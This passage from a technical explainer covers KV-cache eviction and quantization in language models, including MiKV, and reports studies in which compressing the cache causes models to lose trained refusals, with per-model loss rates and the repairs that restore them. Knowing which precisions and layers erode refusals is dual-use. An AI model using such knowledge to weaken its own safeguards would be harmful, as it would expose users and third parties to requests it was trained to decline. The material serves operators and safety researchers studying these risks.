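Chatterjee attributes the decline to distance. Most open models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. Eviction removes the text in between, but the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers. When Chatterjee renumbered them so that all were within 8,192 positions of the query, accuracy stayed between 97 and 100 per cent at every distance. On new tasks, 97 per cent of the checks passed with both the plan and the renumbering, and 63 per cent passed with either alone.

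Distance may not be the whole explanation. With a looser limit of about 40,000 positions, accuracy ranged from 56 to 93 per cent across three sets of sessions, even though the definitions were about 24,000 positions away in all of them. Each set had only five sessions, so some of this variation could be chance. If models do apply distant rules less reliably, protecting a safety rule from deletion may not be enough in a very long session.

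### Refusals learned in training

Eviction has less predictable effects on the refusals that a model learned in training. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that cache compression can either raise or lower a model's resistance to adversarial prompts.

Kim and colleagues give one example of a lost refusal. The context contained a person's phone number, and the user asked for it. With the full cache, Llama 3.1 8B replied that it could not provide personal contact information. When KVzip kept 40 per cent of the cache, the model gave the number. KVzip never deletes the system prompt, so a lost system instruction can't be the reason. Kim and colleagues point out that their method keeps the key-value pairs needed to repeat the text and discards others, which may include pairs that contributed to the refusal. They add that the practical consequences may be limited,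 since an operator who stores a text in the cache usually allows the model to use it.

*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) reports a larger test that found less damage. Qwen2.5-3B received 200 harmful requests, each preceded by system instructions and 2,048 tokens of filler. The software kept only the first four tokens and the last 30 per cent of the text, which must have removed nearly all of the system instructions unless they were very long. Refusals counted by keywords fell by 17.5 percentage points, but a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful showed no change. The model apparently still declined, but without the stock phrases used in the keyword count. In this small model, the trained refusals therefore seem to have survived the loss of the system prompt.

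## Does keeping evicted pairs at low precision repair the damage?

Storing the less important key-value pairs with fewer bits, instead of deleting them, recovers most of the facts that eviction loses. Yang and colleagues proposed this in the paper that described the damage. They did not test whether it makes the model less safe, and later work found that storing the cache at lower precision can weaken the refusals a model learned in training.

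### Rounding a vector to a few bits

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer than the usual 16 bits. INT4 uses four bits, which can distinguish 16 values, INT3 distinguishes eight and INT2 only four. The software spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest number in a vector and rounds every number to the nearest one. For a vector x and N bits, Yang and colleagues use this formula:

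x̂ = α · round((x − β) / α) + β

Here β is the smallest number in the vector, and α = (largest − smallest) / (2ᴺ − 1) is the gap between neighbouring values. The cache stores the rounded integers, along with α and β.

Suppose the vector (0.1, 0.4, −0.3, 6.0) is stored at two bits. The gap between available values is 6.3/3 = 2.1, so those values are −0.3, 1.8, 3.9 and 6.0, and the vector becomes (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 6.0). The outlier, 6.0, makes the gap so wide that the other three numbers round to the same value. At four bits the gap shrinks to 0.42 and the result is (0.12, 0.54, −0.3, 6.0), which is much closer to the original.

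Real keys have this problem. In all four models that Yang and colleagues plotted, a few channels (positions in the vector) held far larger numbers than the rest, in both keys and queries.

### How MiKV works

MiKV (mixed-precision KV cache) ranks the pairs in each head as H2O does. It keeps the top share, say 20 per cent, at high precision and rounds the rest to low precision, so the softmax still runs over every token. When a pair drops out of the top group during generation, MiKV rounds it and cannot restore the lost digits if the pair becomes important again.

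To limit the damage from outliers, MiKV also rescales each channel. While the model reads the prompt, the software records the largest query and key values in the channel, ignoring signs, and computes:

b = √(max|q| / max|k|)

It multiplies the keys by b before rounding them and divides the queries by b. If a channel's maxima are 2 for the query and 8 for the key, b is 0.5. Both maxima become 4, and their product is still 16, so without rounding the attention scores would not change. In a second channel with maxima of 2 for the query and 0.5 for the key, b is 2 and both maxima become 1. Balancing reduces the ratio between the largest keys in the two channels from 16 to 4, so the outlier stretches the rounding scale less. The queries can take the opposite scaling because they stay at 16 bits.

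### What the method recovers

In line retrieval, keeping evicted pairs at three or four bits is enough to recover almost everything. The table shows correct answers without balancing, with cache size relative to the full cache in brackets.

| Pairs kept at 16 bits | Rest at INT4 | Rest at INT3 | Rest at INT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0% (63%) | 99.8% (59%) | 84.6% (56%) |
| 25% | 100.0% (45%) | 99.8% (40%) | 68.0% (35%) |
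| 20% | 100.0% (41%) | 100.0% (36%) | 64.0% (32%) |

With 25 per cent of pairs at 16 bits and the rest at INT3, the cache takes up 40 per cent of its full size and the model answers 99.8 per cent of the questions correctly. H2O reached 43.2 per cent with a larger cache. INT2 is too coarse without balancing, which raises its accuracy in the bottom row from 64.0 to 92.6 per cent. In the Galileo example, MiKV at half the full size gave word for word the same answer as the full cache.

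Giving each channel of the keys its own scale works better still, raising the 92.6 per cent to 99.2 per cent in a simulation. Yang and colleagues did not adopt this method, because each scale would then cover many tokens, making it awkward to move a single token's pair from high to low precision.

The size of the cache follows from simple arithmetic. With a fifth of the pairs at 16 bits and the rest at two:

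0.2 + 0.8 × 2/16 = 0.30

If the scales α and β take 16 bits each and cover 64 numbers, they add half a bit per number, which brings the total to 32.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues report 33 per cent.

This also sets a minimum size, because a two-bit cache takes up 2.5/16, or about 16 per cent, of the full size even with no pairs at 16 bits. Yang and colleagues approached this minimum by rounding the important pairs as well. Accuracy was 92.4 per cent at 23 per cent of full size, 92.0 at 18 per cent and 65.0 at 16 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the important pairs had eight, four and two bits in these three tests. The important pairs therefore don't need the full 16 bits, but ranking the pairs and giving the important ones four bits instead of two raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for very little extra memory.

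Eviction can hold a cache at any fixed size, while MiKV's cache keeps growing with the text. The million-token text whose cache takes 328 GB in Llama-3-70B would still need about 51 GB even at MiKV's minimum size.

On ordinary chat requests, MiKV made little difference to quality. Yang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares two answers to the same request. GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-70b-chat's answers with MiKV to its answers with the full cache 50.9 per cent of the time when MiKV cut the cache to half its full size, 51.1 per cent at a quarter and 48.6 per cent at a fifth. Equal quality would give 50 per cent. Most AlpacaEval requests are short, so these results are weak evidence about long contexts.

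Later in 2024, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues combined eviction with quantization in *More Tokens, Lower Precision*, deleting the lowest-ranked tokens and rounding the rest. For the same memory, a cache can hold 128 tokens at 16 bits or 512 at four bits. When SnapKV chose the tokens for Llama-3-8B, keeping 512 at four bits instead of 128 at 16 bits raised the LongBench score from 35.7 to 39.7, and the score for finding a planted sentence from 83.7 to 97.2. With 512 tokens at two bits, the LongBench score dropped to 20.2. The approach keeps memory within a fixed budget, which MiKV can't do, but the deleted tokens can't be recovered.

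### Low precision within a fixed budget

That loss matters when the ranking is poor. Zhu and colleagues stored some blocks of their assistant's conversations in INT4 while holding total memory at 20 per cent of the full cache. When the question was hidden, recall of facts such as the allergy rose only from 0.00 to 0.01.

This budget leaves room for only about seven blocks chosen by score. The memory for those seven can hold at most 28 blocks at INT4, so about 108 of the conversation's 161 blocks are still lost.

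MiKV would keep every pair. With the 25 blocks of opening and recent tokens at 16 bits and the other 136 at INT4, it would need the memory of 25 + 136/4 = 59 full blocks, or 37 per cent of the full cache. At INT2 it would need 26 per cent, before overhead. The experiment is therefore no evidence that storing pairs at INT4 destroys the facts in them. The problem is that even at INT2, a 20 per cent budget can't hold every pair unless the recent ones are rounded too.

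### Lost refusals

Yang and colleagues tested MiKV on knowledge, maths, code, retrieval and chat, but none of these benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured this in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, for a simpler scheme that rounds every pair to the same number of bits. They gave 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark to eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the requests it refused with a 16-bit cache and counted how many it answered with a rounded one. A classifier judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 94 per cent of a sample of 200. The models had no system prompt, so all the refusals came from training.

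The table gives the share of refusals lost, in per cent, for six of the models.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise Mistral-7B at four bits because its perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37, so an operator monitoring perplexity alone would notice nothing. But the model's overall refusal rate also changed little, falling from 63.1 to 61.9 per cent. It answered 50 requests that it had previously refused, and must have refused about 44 that it had previously answered. This looks more like borderline cases switching in both directions than a general loss of caution, though each newly answered request can still do harm.

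Qwen-2.5-7B lost nearly all its refusals on AdvBench, but it also broke down in general. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and the classifier counted 97 per cent of its answers to harmless questions as refusals. Any routine quality check would have caught this. Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction. At three bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31, yet the model lost only 1.7 per cent of its refusals.

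A test in the serving program vLLM is more worrying for operators because it used real software and a setting that looks mild. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B with two 8-bit cache formats on 100 of the requests. The model lost 30 of its 99 refusals with e5m2 and seven with e4m3. In simulation, it had lost only 0.2 per cent with evenly spaced 8-bit values. The e5m2 format uses most of its bits to cover a wide range of magnitudes and is coarse within that range. Between 1 and 2, for instance, it can store only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

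### Why rounding affects refusals, and what helps

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal vectors, while perplexity reflects all of them. If those few directions lie in channels with small numbers, an outlier elsewhere can make the rounding too coarse to preserve them, as happened with the first three numbers in the example above.

Xu and colleagues rounded only the most sensitive layer of each model to three bits. Mistral-7B lost 34.2 per cent of its refusals with a single scale for the whole layer and 7.9 per cent with a separate scale for each channel, so most of the harm came from sharing a scale. In Qwen-2.5-7B, separate scales reduced the loss only from 68.8 to 31.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues also describe the refusal directions as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the full vector. That figure depends on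 an assumption about how weak the refusal signal is, so it is less convincing than the experiment.

Which repair works depends on the model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the first two of 28 layers at 16 bits cut the loss at four bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent. The reported 7 per cent increase in memory is actually the share of layers protected. Each of those layers takes four times the space, so the four-bit cache grows by about 21 per cent. For Gemma-2-9B at two bits, using a separate scale for every 64 channels was enough to cut the loss from 91.8 to 2.7 per cent. The same change lowered Mistral-7B's loss at four bits only to 7.3 per cent and did almost nothing for Qwen-2.5-7B.

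These results don't show how well MiKV would preserve refusals. In Llama-2 it uses a separate scale for every 64 channels, and balancing reduces outliers further, so it may keep more refusals intact than the simple scheme did. But its smallest caches hold 80 per cent of the pairs at two bits, and at that precision all eleven models lost at least half of their refusals under the simple scheme.

Of the repairs Xu and colleagues tried, the closest to MiKV used attention to choose two layers to keep at 16 bits. It was not the best repair for any of the four models they compared. Qwen-2.5-7B still lost 88.9 per cent of its refusals, because the method picked layers 5 and 22 when the damage came mainly from layer 0. The comparison is indirect, since MiKV uses attention to choose tokens within every layer, but it suggests that refusals do not always depend on the parts of a cache that receive the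 most attention.

### A deleted safety prompt and a disturbed refusal

Eviction can weaken safety by deleting the operator's rule from the cache. Quantization keeps the rule there but can still weaken safety by disturbing the processing that produces a trained refusal.

Xu and colleagues also added a safety prompt and rounded it along with the rest of the cache. At four bits, the prompt cut Mistral-7B's lost refusals from 15.2 to 0.6 per cent, which supports Yang and colleagues' idea that a safety prompt can survive at low precision. It helped Qwen-2.5-7B less, which still lost 79.9 per cent of its refusals.

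Storing the safety prompt at two bits helped some models and hurt others. Mistral-7B's loss fell from 79.9 to 44.9 per cent, but LLaMA-3.1-8B's rose from 58.1 to 74.4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the badly rounded prompt adds noise in models where refusals depend on only a few layers. An operator who stores a safety prompt at two bits instead of deleting it could therefore make the model less safe.

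### Deployment

Quantization is much easier than eviction to add to serving software, because every token keeps its place in the cache and just takes less space. Xu and colleagues call it a production default in the serving programs vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, although the automatic setting in their own vLLM test was 16 bits.

Low precision also works well on ordinary tasks. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) found that KIVI, a method that gives each channel of the keys its own scale, had the most stable quality at four bits. Its cache took up about 31 per cent of the full size, while SnapKV kept 25 per cent. On news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.2 with the full cache, 27.0 with KIVI and 23.0 with SnapKV. But SnapKV was the fastest on long texts and beat the full cache on some question-answering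 tasks. KIVI also preserves refusals better than simple rounding does. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it cut Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal loss at four bits from 90.3 to 13.8 per cent.

*KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to eviction. The first is that policies such as H2O need the attention scores from every step, but FlashAttention, the fast method that production systems use to compute attention, processes these scores in small pieces on the chip and never writes them to main memory. H2O's original code avoids the problem by using a slower method.

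The second obstacle is that vLLM frees memory only in whole blocks of about 16 tokens, so a block stays occupied if even one of its tokens is kept. Suppose a policy evicts 14,400 of 16,000 tokens during generation, leaving 1,600 spread over 1,000 blocks. Mao and colleagues say that this frees almost no memory. If the remaining tokens were scattered at random, about 18 per cent of the blocks would be empty (0.9¹⁶), still far less than the 90 per cent of tokens evicted.

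TriAttention, a method from Mao and colleagues, avoids both obstacles. It scores tokens using stable patterns in the model's queries and keys instead of attention scores, and about every 128 tokens it moves the retained tokens together to empty whole blocks. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, it matched the full cache's 40.8 per cent with a cache limited to 3,072 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, it scored 32.9 per cent, against 20.0 for SnapKV.

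MiKV shares the first obstacle, since it ranks pairs by attention as H2O does. The second is less serious because MiKV deletes nothing. Its software has to manage two storage formats and move pairs between them, but it can group pairs by precision and fill any gaps, because storage order doesn't affect attention once the pairs' positions are encoded. MiKV also works with other ranking rules, so a score like TriAttention's could in principle replace H2O's.
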